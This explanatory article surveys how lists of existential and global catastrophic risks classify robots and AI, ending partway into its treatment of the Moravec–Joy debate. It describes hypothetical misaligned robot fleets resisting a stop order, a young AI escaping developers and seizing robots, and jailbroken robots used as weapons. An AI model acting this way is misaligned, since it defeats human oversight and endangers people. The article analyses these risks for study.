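# Robots and AI as existential risks: how they are classified, ranked and debated

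## What counts as a robot, and what counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who work on such risks disagree about how robots relate to the danger from artificial intelligence (AI). Some treat robots as a danger in their own right. Others see them as a minor part of the danger from AI, as equipment that AI would need before it could do without people, or as weapons. They disagree partly because philosophers, engineers and lawmakers use the same words in different senses.

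### Existential and global catastrophic risks

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. His scale of scope runs from a single person to "pan-generational", which means all or almost all future generations. His scale of severity runs from imperceptible, through endurable, to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A risk is existential when it is both pan-generational and crushing. This classification does not depend on probability, so a very unlikely risk can still be existential.

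A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, though people might survive and recover from it. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a catastrophe of this size. It killed tens of millions of people, by some estimates 3 to 6 percent of everyone then alive, but never came close to ending the species. Bostrom points out that the pandemic and both world wars scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he drew a similar distinction between "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, and "terminal" ones, which annihilate them or cripple them for good.

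Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. He believed most people would disagree. With today's population of a little over 8 billion, the 99 percent war would leave about 80 million survivors, and Bostrom would count it as existential if civilization never recovered. His category also includes futures that are technologically advanced but irreparably bad, so a world where people live under the permanent control of machines could qualify even if no one had been killed.

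In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. For example, one can judge a catastrophe by how history turns out afterwards or by humanity's prospects at the time, and one can measure the loss in expected value or in potential. The definition of "humanity" matters for robots in particular. Bostrom uses the word to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, and he thinks a change that took our descendants outside the species *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe. That leaves room to argue over whether intelligent machines could ever count as heirs.

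American law defines existential risk more narrowly. In Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, the term means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Permanent subjugation would fall outside that definition, though it might still count as a global catastrophic risk, which the statute defines in terms of events that significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale.

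### Robots, embodied AI and AI takeover

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically with some autonomy, such as a drone or a self-driving car. The robotics association euRobotics includes both in its glossary for the general public but excludes chatbots, web crawlers and other software "bots" because they are not physical machines.

Engineers define a robot more formally. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) calls it a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that can travel, handle objects or position them. "Actuated" means driven by motors or something similar. A draft of the same vocabulary (ISO, 2025) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. An arm that a person steers remotely lacks this autonomy, and the draft classifies it as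 a "robotic device". Tamás Haidegger's *Taxonomy and Standards in Robotics* (2021) would count it as a robot, since its definition covers machines that follow a program, are controlled by a remote operator or compute their own decisions. The difference matters for drones, many of which have a human pilot on the ground.

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine it controls. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places it where classical robots overlap with agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence. This excludes a welding arm that repeats one programmed path, which has little or no AI, and a chatbot, which has no body. The paper concedes that the term is partly a marketing technique to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. The term is also vague enough that *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and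 colleagues, 2026) counts even a face-recognition door control as the simplest kind of embodied system. Many people use "physical AI" to mean the same thing, although euRobotics uses it for a merger of materials science, engineering, biology and other fields to make better robots.

Much recent work on embodied AI relies on robot foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained to turn images and instructions into robot movements. Engineers usually call them vision-language-action models. As *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes, developers commonly start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations of robots at work. When the robot is running, an encoder converts each camera image into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a patch of the image. A language model processes these tokens together with the instruction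 ("put the box on the shelf") and the current position of the robot's joints. A smaller network then takes random numbers and, guided by the language model's output, refines them into a short sequence of movements. A current example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). It takes up to four camera views and produces 50 steps of movement at a time. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps, then switches to a new sequence computed from fresh images. Most of the robots in the paper run at 50 steps a second, so they switch sequences every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

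RT-2, an older model from Google DeepMind, shows the link between language and motion more clearly because it produced movements as text. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) divided each dimension of an arm's movement into 256 levels. The model responded to an instruction with a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which software converted into motion. The AI that controls a robot can also run outside it. The largest version of RT-2 was too big for an onboard computer, so the team ran it in a cloud data centre and queried it over the network, at one to three commands a second. The same service could control several robots.

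Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A cart with a jammed wheel is broken, and a cart reprogrammed by a thief serves the thief's goal, so neither is misaligned in this sense. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. AI can be misaligned without any prospect of takeover. For example, a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned high ratings in training may well be misaligned, but it does not control anything.

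### Four descriptions of one warehouse

A single AI model can already coordinate a large fleet of robots. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported in July that Amazon had more than 1 million warehouse robots when it introduced DeepFleet, a model that coordinates their movements. Amazon compares DeepFleet to a traffic management system for a congested city and says it improves the fleet's travel time by 10 percent.

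Suppose another company has a more capable fleet, in which one AI model runs ten thousand robots, including carts and lifting arms, and also orders stock, pays suppliers and writes the staff rota. One night the robots keep working after a manager tells them to stop, and they block the aisle to the main power switch. People with different views of robots and AI risk would focus on different facts about that night.

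Those who regard robots as a separate hazard would look at how many machines there are, how strong they are, and how many more a company will have next year. On a small scale, robots could injure people. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a swarm of robots that gets caught in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. On the largest scale, robots could become so numerous and capable that they displace humanity, as a competitor would. On this view, both dangers justify listing robots separately from AI.

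If robots are only one of many channels through which AI acts, the hazard is the model in the data centre, which has misaligned goals. That model could also empty a company's accounts or send the night shift home with a forged message, so disconnecting every robot would leave most of the problem in place. Perlo and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that many risks from embodied AI are extensions of risks from powerful AI without a body, but they hold that the meeting of the virtual and physical worlds creates some new ones.

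Some people think AI would need robots before it could do without humans. A fleet of warehouse robots can carry boxes, but it cannot mine copper or manufacture processors. If people never came back to work, its batteries would wear out, the power grid would fail, and the data centre would need new chips. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future course of AI, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and multiply if every human were gone. An AI that still needed people could do enormous harm, or rule over them, but it could not outlast them. On this view, warehouse robots mainly show how much of the economy machines can run. They would matter much more during an industrial explosion, which is rapid growth of the physical economy once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves.

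Perhaps the robots ignored the manager because a director or an intruder had ordered them to, in which case the AI may have been working exactly as that person intended. People who think of robots as weapons in human hands would ask who can command the fleet, and what happens when an army buys the same model for machines that carry guns. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a drone that a soldier steers all the way to its target does not count as one. Civilian robots can become weapons too. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which commercial robots proved vulnerable to jailbreaking, the use of crafted instructions to get past an AI model's safety rules. They warn that attackers could use it to make robots detonate explosives or run into people.

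A person can accept more than one of these descriptions. If a misaligned AI seized armed robots that a government had built, for example, the event would fit at least two of them. But the descriptions call for different remedies. Limiting the number of robots would do little about a misaligned model with access to bank accounts. If the danger is an owner who wants a private army, making the model perfectly obedient would not help.

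### Why the classification matters

How people classify a danger affects who studies it. Roboticists have worked on safety for decades, and their tools include control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a machine within a safe set of states. These tools suit problems such as keeping a cart from hitting somebody. Machine-learning researchers, who have different training and mostly publish elsewhere, study whether the model controlling the cart has picked up goals that nobody intended. Haidegger argues more generally that international cooperation and research coordination in robotics depend on shared names for the parts of the field.

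Classifying robots as an existential risk can also affect who pays for robot safety. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is that altruists should maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He starts from a conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives, so reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) has an expected value of 100 million lives. Funders who accept this arithmetic have a strong reason to ask whether robots could end humanity's future or could only injure and impoverish people, because the answer determines which budget covers robot safety. Funders who reject the arithmetic have less reason to care about the classification.

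Regulators also divide their work by category. According to Perlo and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act overlaps with its machinery rules that target robots, creating a tangle of requirements. The imaginary warehouse might have to satisfy both. An armed version of the fleet would concern the diplomats who discuss lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but it is hard to name any agency whose job is to track how close machines are to running without people. Technical standards are divided too. ISO has one committee for robotics and another that writes the standards for driverless vehicles that follow a path set by markers or external guidance commands. A cart that takes its route from a central AI model could plausibly belong to either.

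In the United States, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and must report to Congress every ten years. They work with designees of other officials, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Administrator of NASA. The examples of threats in the U.S. Code include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies", but the examples don't name robots or AI. The officials therefore have to decide whether a fleet of robots counts as an emerging technology.

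## Where lists of global catastrophic risks put robots and AI

Most lists of global catastrophic risks have an entry for AI and none for robots. A few cover robots under another heading, such as nanotechnology, and one well-known survey combined AI and robotics in a single entry. A missing entry doesn't always mean the list's compilers thought robots were safe, because some had other reasons for leaving risks out.

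### Lists with no entry for robots

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires American officials to coordinate an assessment of global risks. AI isn't among the law's examples of threats, but the officials included it. They asked for help from a research centre that RAND, a policy research organization, runs for the Department of Homeland Security. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

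They describe two ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe. It could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. It could also destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and perhaps leave people without control over their own affairs. Their summary has no entry for robots. The closest thing in it is a mention of "sky bots", part of a speculative idea for containing the material that a supervolcano throws out. (RAND researchers wrote about robots, and about extinction, in separate papers in 2025.)

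An older list comes from a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. It covered superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), nanotechnology, pandemics, wars and nuclear terrorism. The report does not use the word "robot". Participants could add their own risks, and the suggestions the report mentions include totalitarian world government and contamination brought back by space probes. The suggestion closest to a robot attack is a high-tech war against societies that rely on fragile computer systems.

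*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), published by the Global Challenges Foundation, sorts a longer list of risks into four groups. "Current" risks include climate change and nuclear war. "Exogenic" risks, which come from outside human society, are asteroids and supervolcanoes. AI is an "emerging" risk, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences, but robots are not on the list. Bad global governance is the only risk in the fourth group.

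The best-known public warning about AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023. Many AI researchers and company heads signed it. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it doesn't mention robots. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI and divides its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate category for robots.

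### Lists that put robots under another heading

The World Economic Forum gave robots a more prominent place in 2017. ITWeb (2017) reported that 750 experts assessed 30 global risks and 13 underlying trends for the Forum's annual risk report. The Forum added a special set of questions about 12 emerging technologies (*Do you understand the risks of technological progress?*, 2017), one of which was "artificial intelligence and robotics". *Understanding the Technology Risks Landscape* (World Economic Forum, 2017) begins its definition of this entry with machines that can substitute for humans.

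Of the 12 technologies, the experts thought AI and robotics had the greatest potential benefits, the greatest potential for harm and the greatest need for better governance. However, they rated AI and robotics together, so the survey doesn't show how much of their concern was about robots. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017* followed the survey results with a chapter on AI, which discusses machines with greater general intelligence than humans and the transfer of decisions from people to AI programs. More recent editions have an entry called "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", a name that leaves out robotics.

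In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom treats some robots as extremely dangerous but classifies them under nanotechnology. He sorts risks by outcome. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach the advanced "posthuman" stage that he hopes for. In a "shriek", they reach it in a narrow and undesirable form, and in a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually loses what people value. He lists the bangs roughly from most to least probable, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. The weapon he describes is a self-replicating robot the size of a bacterium that could consume the biosphere by feeding on organic matter.

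Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs and again among the shrieks, in case it rules people instead of killing them. Larger robots appear only in a footnote, where he considers a conventional war in which robots of roughly human ability exterminate humanity. He calls this idea common in the mass media and rates its probability as "extremely small". The word "robot" otherwise occurs only in the nanotechnology passage, a remark about films and two titles in the bibliography. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had grouped robotics with genetics and nanotechnology as dangers of the new century.

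In 2013 Bostrom revised his classification into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization (reaching technological maturity in a bad form) and subsequent ruination (reaching it in a good form, then losing it). None is defined by a technology, so neither AI nor robots could have a class of their own.

Robots appear most often in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), which covers only AI. The paper lists several dozen ways AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilization, and many of them involve robots.

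| List | Where AI appears | Where robots appear | Sorting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Existential Risks* (2002) | Superintelligence, among the bangs and the shrieks | Microscopic robots under nanotechnology; robot war in a footnote | Outcome |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Own entry, for superintelligent AI | Absent | Cause of death |
| Bostrom (2013) | No class of its own | No class of their own | Outcome |
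| Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) | Own entry | No entry | Technology or event, grouped by origin |
| World Economic Forum (2017) | Joint entry with robotics | Joint entry with AI | Technology |
| Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) | Subject of the whole list | In entries at several levels | Power of the AI, and who causes the disaster |
| One-sentence statement (2023) | The risk it warns about | Absent | None |
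| Willis and colleagues (2024) | Own entry | No entry | Type of hazard |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Subject of the whole report | No category of their own | Cause of harm |

### One robot disaster under different sorting rules

Suppose a country puts one AI model in charge of a million armed robots. During a border clash, an officer sends a badly worded order, and the model applies it to everyone. The robots kill most of the world's people before they break down, and the scattered survivors never rebuild an industrial society.

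A list sorted by technology would put this under AI, or under "AI and robotics" if it used the Forum's heading. Either heading identifies the industry involved but gives little information about what went wrong.

Sorting by cause would separate the officer's mistake from other ways of reaching the same result. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that divides AI dangers by whether they arise before or after deployment and whether their cause is internal or external to the system. The officer's mistake is an external, accidental cause after deployment. The cause would be internal if the model had turned on people because of its own goals, and external and intentional if the officer had meant to kill everyone.

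If deaths are classified by the mechanism of harm, the robots' victims count as war deaths. They would fit Sandberg and Bostrom's question about the total killed in all wars. They might also fit under deaths from superintelligent AI, but only if the model was superintelligent, and a model that misreads an order may not be.

Turchin and Denkenberger sort risks by the level of AI and place an almost identical example, "wrong command to robotic army", at an early level, well before superintelligence. Bostrom's 2002 classification depends on the outcome. The disaster is a crunch because some people survived but never recovered, and it would have been a bang if the robots had killed everyone.

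These rules suggest different precautions. Under a rule about causes, the precaution is to add a check to the chain of command, since a second officer might have caught the mistake, while a rule about outcomes favors storing food and technical manuals, which might help survivors recover.

Giving robots their own entry on a technology list would make them easier to notice but would also make double counting more likely, because the same deaths could appear under AI, robots and war. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey already has this kind of overlap. It asks separately about all wars and about nuclear wars, so readers can't simply add up its figures.

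### Where robots enter Turchin and Denkenberger's levels

Turchin and Denkenberger arrange their examples in a grid. Each row is a level of AI power. Because they expect AI to grow more powerful over time, the row also roughly indicates how long people have to prepare. The columns show the cause of the catastrophe, which could be careless people, malicious people, people who knowingly take a risk for profit, the AI itself, or many parties interacting, as in an arms race. Turchin and Denkenberger chose the columns to show where to direct prevention. Better training might stop a careless operator, for example, but controlling an arms race requires rules that bind everyone in it.

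The lowest level is narrow AI, which can play games or drive cars but cannot improve itself. The upper part of this level includes "robotic brains", systems with some command of language that might run self-driving cars, military drones or home robots. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger thought these systems could appear as early as 2024. The robot foundation models described in the previous section fit this description fairly well, although "narrow" is an awkward word for a model that handles text, pictures and movement.

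One example at this level is a swarm of "slaughterbots", small drones that recognize people and kill them with explosives. The name comes from a video that attracted worldwide attention in 2017. Turchin and Denkenberger consider the scene in the video unlikely to become a global catastrophe. But they think cheap drones with precise targeting could become weapons of mass destruction, and that an arms race in them could lead to an accidental world war. They still expect drones to add to global instability more than to cause a catastrophe on their own.

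Turchin and Denkenberger worry more about a computer virus with some AI in it that spreads to machines of many kinds. The danger depends on how many machines it infects and how much damage each can do. Such a virus would need to infect only a few nuclear weapons control systems, but a great many home robots, because they are much weaker. They don't expect extinction if a virus reaches only one type of target, such as cars or factories, but they think an attack on billions of sophisticated and largely autonomous robots might cause it. If such viruses developed gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a synchronized attack would leave much less time to do this.

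The virus scenario is the paper's best argument for paying attention to robots separately. An attack in 2040 would be worse than one in 2030 even if the AI were no cleverer, because it could reach more dangerous hardware. Someone who tracked only the abilities of AI models would miss this increase in danger.

The next level is "young AI", which begins near human ability and can improve itself. The grid's example for the lower end of this level is "robots replace humans", which is in the column for many interacting parties because no one has to intend it. Turchin and Denkenberger argue from ecology that the biggest threat to a species is usually a shrinking niche and competitors crowding it out, rather than predators killing its members. The equivalent for people would be their labour losing its value. The paper also discusses this kind of replacement under narrow AI, so the boundary between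 the two levels is loose.

A young AI that had escaped its developers would probably hide, improve itself and acquire robots and other resources. It would hurry because people would try to shut it down and rival AIs might appear. It could use a virus to take over existing robots. It might also need human workers for a time, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it could enslave them until it had mastered nanotechnology.

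"Mature AI" is AI that has already taken control of the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy. At this level, robots could become dangerous if the AI controlling them failed. If it halted, military drones might carry on without supervision and start wars. Robots on distant space missions might rebel because orders would take too long to reach them.

This sequence follows a forecast by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one system starts to improve itself and quickly overtakes all the others. If many systems improved at the same time, AIs at several of the levels could exist at once, and it would be harder to tell from the rows how much time people had left. Turchin and Denkenberger allow for this possibility and devote a section to wars between AIs.

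### How people rank the risks

The two most common criteria for ranking risks are probability and severity. The median answers to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey show that the order can change completely depending on how severe a disaster must be to count.

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
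| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Participants rated natural pandemics six times as likely as superintelligent AI to kill at least a million people, but AI a hundred times as likely to cause extinction. They gave the same figure for AI killing a billion people as for AI causing extinction, which suggests that they expected few survivors if AI ever killed on that scale. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 percent.

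Sandberg and Bostrom say readers should treat these numbers with caution. The survey was informal, and the participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. The results also omit blank answers, which would push the medians up if some people left a question blank because they thought the probability was zero.

The other lists contain fewer numbers. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, but he gave no separate figure for AI. Pamlin and Armstrong describe their own estimates as placeholders that later work should improve. Turchin and Denkenberger leave relative probabilities to future research. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain" and say there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. The only estimate in these sources for extinction from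 robots as a separate cause is Bostrom's "extremely small" for the robot war.

People deciding where to spend money also consider tractability, which is how much difference extra effort would make, and neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem already receives. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often multiply three quantities:

- the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem;
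- the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve;
- the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources.

The last quantity measures neglectedness. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10 percent in a $10 million field, but by only 0.1 percent in a $1 billion field. Bostrom made a similar point in 2002, complaining that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He thought a million dollars could transform research on those risks but would be "a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace.

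Willis and colleagues recommend planning for a hazard when adequate evidence supports its assessment, and funding research to reduce uncertainty about the others. For AI, they suggest ways to prevent a catastrophe, such as human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk areas, but no ways to recover from one, because they think the possible outcomes are too uncertain.

These criteria can conflict for robots. A disaster that robots cause without advanced AI may be less likely to end in extinction, which lowers its severity. But if specialists in existential risk mostly study AI models, a small amount of money might achieve more in work on robots. Turchin and Denkenberger call some AI dangers "orphaned", meaning that they have been described in print but are missing from current discussion. They suggest that some risks are more fashionable than others, and that some are overlooked amid conflicts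 between groups of researchers.

### Whether a missing entry means that robots are harmless

Pamlin and Armstrong give several reasons for leaving risks off their list. Some risks, such as tsunamis, have too limited an impact. A nearby gamma-ray burst could be devastating, but nothing useful can be done about it. Other risks are already covered by existing entries. Population growth, for instance, does its damage through climate change and ecological collapse, which are both on the list. Robots could be missing for the same reason if AI is what makes them dangerous. Their absence would support the conclusion that they are harmless only if they were left out because their impact is too limited.

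Lists may omit items for reasons other than low risk. Willis and colleagues studied the hazards their government sponsors had asked about, so the absence of robots from their list reflects that request as well as any judgement about danger. Turchin and Denkenberger left some items out of their survey of narrow AI to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

The threshold for inclusion also affects which risks are listed. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster. Pamlin and Armstrong included them, as did Willis and colleagues, whose assessment covers global catastrophes as well as extinction. Robots could likewise be a minor extinction risk and still be able to kill millions of people.

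The best evidence for the inference is Bostrom's footnote, because there he considers robots and dismisses the danger, though he gives no reason. Elsewhere in the paper he warns of a "good-story bias", which makes dramatic futures such as a war with robot warriors seem more likely than they are because people have seen them in films. That is a fair reason to distrust the intuition that robots will rise up, but it doesn't show how likely a robot war is. His dismissal also covers only a conventional war against robots about as capable as people, not robots controlled by a superintelligence or a human dictator.

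## The view that robots would replace humanity as competitors

Robots could displace people without fighting the kind of war that Bostrom dismissed. Around 2000, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to outcompete people in the marketplace, while Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that robots would multiply out of control. Joy's argument applies much better to microbes than to robots. Moravec's has held up better, and researchers now make a similar case about AI in general.

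### Moravec's argument from competition

Moravec set out his argument in his late-1990s book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. He had already published a timetable in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match a human retina, and ten trillion to match a whole brain. Computers were becoming a thousand times faster every twenty years, so he expected robots with the brainpower of reptiles in the 2000s and robots that could reason like people in the 2030s.

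The book's argument starts from ecology. In a passage that Joy (2000) quotes in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Moravec says that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. His example is South America, which was separate from North America ten million years ago and full of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the continents joined at Panama, placental mammals arrived from the north. Their metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing were only slightly more effective, but Moravec says they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

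He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, and their bids would push prices higher than people could afford. Suppose a family rents a field for $5,000 a year and lives on what it grows. A robot company could earn $50,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels to power its machines, so it offers the landlord $20,000. The family has to leave, though no robot has threatened it. Robots might make clothes and furniture almost free, but they can't make more land, and if companies outbid people for every field, the family will starve.

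People may not be able to earn a living in competition with robots. Economists point out that people can still find work when machines are better at everything, because it is most profitable to use the machines where their lead is greatest. But this principle, called comparative advantage, doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a robot costs $1 an hour to run and cleans ten times as fast as a person, no employer has a reason to pay the person more than 10 cents an hour.

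Income from property is different, because a family that owned its field could rent it to the robot company and live well. Moravec wrote in 1993 that the owners of automated businesses would keep collecting profits after the last worker had left. He compared them to feudal lords and doubted that a majority with the vote would tolerate them for long.

Moravec expected governments to intervene. They could tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. His models were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour already filled the role of robots. Voters would have to protect this income, and he called the vote one of the very few advantages people would keep. He also wanted laws built into the software of robot companies, so that the companies would have no desire to cheat.

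Moravec saw several weaknesses in this plan. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive companies away. Companies competing for customers would learn to manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Companies would also move dangerous research into space to avoid high taxes on Earth. In a prediction archived by Elon University, he imagined a bankrupt company leaving its space factories with no one in charge. The factories would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and turn the materials around them into more machines.

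In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec writes that robots could quickly "displace us from existence", but that this alarms him less than it does many people because he considers them humanity's children. He wanted the human race to have a comfortable retirement and then "bow out". Joy replied that the robots would in no sense be our children. They disagree about values as well as forecasts. Bostrom allows that humanity could have heirs outside *Homo sapiens*, but Moravec's economic argument does not show that the winners of a bidding war would be worthy heirs.

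The marsupial analogy is weaker than the economic argument. Opossums survived in South America, and one species spread north as far as Canada. More importantly, humans, unlike marsupials, could tax their competitors and write laws for them. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, objects that Moravec presents a false choice between people and robots, since anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it could use the same knowledge to improve human minds. Those improvements might help people who could afford them, but not those who had already lost their income.

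*SIAM News*, a newspaper for mathematicians, carried a more favourable review, *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000). Case finds little in the history of AI to support Moravec's larger claims, and mentions a robot that was taken out of service after a month because it strayed down a staircase in a "no robot zone". But he accepts that most workers could become unemployable at any wage within Moravec's forty years. Moravec expected robots to take the lowest-paid jobs first and work upwards, whereas Case saw computers taking the jobs of middle managers and skilled production workers.

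### Joy's argument from self-replication

Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He traced his worry to 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. It quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, about people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage, and he found support for it in Moravec's book.

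Joy's own argument covers robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thinks they differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, "one bot can become many". Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying might disable a machine or a network. Robots, engineered organisms or microscopic machines that copied themselves out of control could do similar damage to the physical world.

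Joy also thought an individual or a small group could use the new technologies to cause destruction that had once required a state. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale activities. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, which made them harder to contain than secret military projects.

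Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as they were in 2000, which he thought might be enough for human-level intelligence. He argued that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by giving up some kinds of research. He rejected colonizing space as an alternative because it would leave most people behind and the danger might follow the colonists. He also rejected defensive shields because they could be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. For example, a swarm of tiny machines patrolling the biosphere for rogue replicators might attack the biosphere itself.

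Joy cited as precedent the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, and the international conventions that followed on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time, because inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would need an ethical code and the courage to report violations. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention but kept making biological weapons in secret.

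### The replies to Joy

Several critics doubted that machines could reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-replicating machine half a century earlier, but Toth-Fejel pointed out that nobody had built one. He added that if engineers did build one, they could design it so that its copies never mutated. Joy had cited the discovery of a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, that helps to assemble copies of itself. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called this a very long way from machines that copy themselves.

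John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid wrote two replies to Bill Joy. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accuse him of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the later ones easy. They also accuse him of tunnel vision, because he looks at technology without the society around it. Their main example is nuclear power. As they recount in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), experts in 1974 predicted about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100. Protests, regulation and accidents had slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had recently met similar resistance.

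These examples show that forecasts based on technology alone can be badly wrong. They don't fully answer Joy, though. A nuclear plant is enormous and needs a licence, so opponents know where to protest, but Joy was worried about what a few people could do without anyone's permission.

Brown and Duguid also argued that robots were too limited to be rivals. They said that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. Robot foundation models have made these claims badly out of date. Brown and Duguid also cited a poll of experts at the Humanoids 2000 robotics conference, who rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five. Their collective answer was zero. The poll shows what roboticists believed in 2000, but it is weak evidence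 about the distant future, especially as Moravec was himself a leading roboticist.

The critics had a stronger case against relinquishment. The Register described Joy's system of inspections as impractical. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies but rejected his remedy. In a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, a roboticist answering Joy put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero". He argued that a company that slightly improves one process grows at its competitors' expense, so no company can hold back without losing ground. He recalled a slogan from American industry in the 1980s: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." He trusted instead in defences that would develop like an immune system, with perhaps a thousand times as many people working on a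 cure as had made the disease.

The speaker's reasoning makes Joy's remedy look unlikely to work, but it also supports Moravec's view. If competition forces every company to automate, it could also force them to stop employing people.

### Why self-replication fits robots badly

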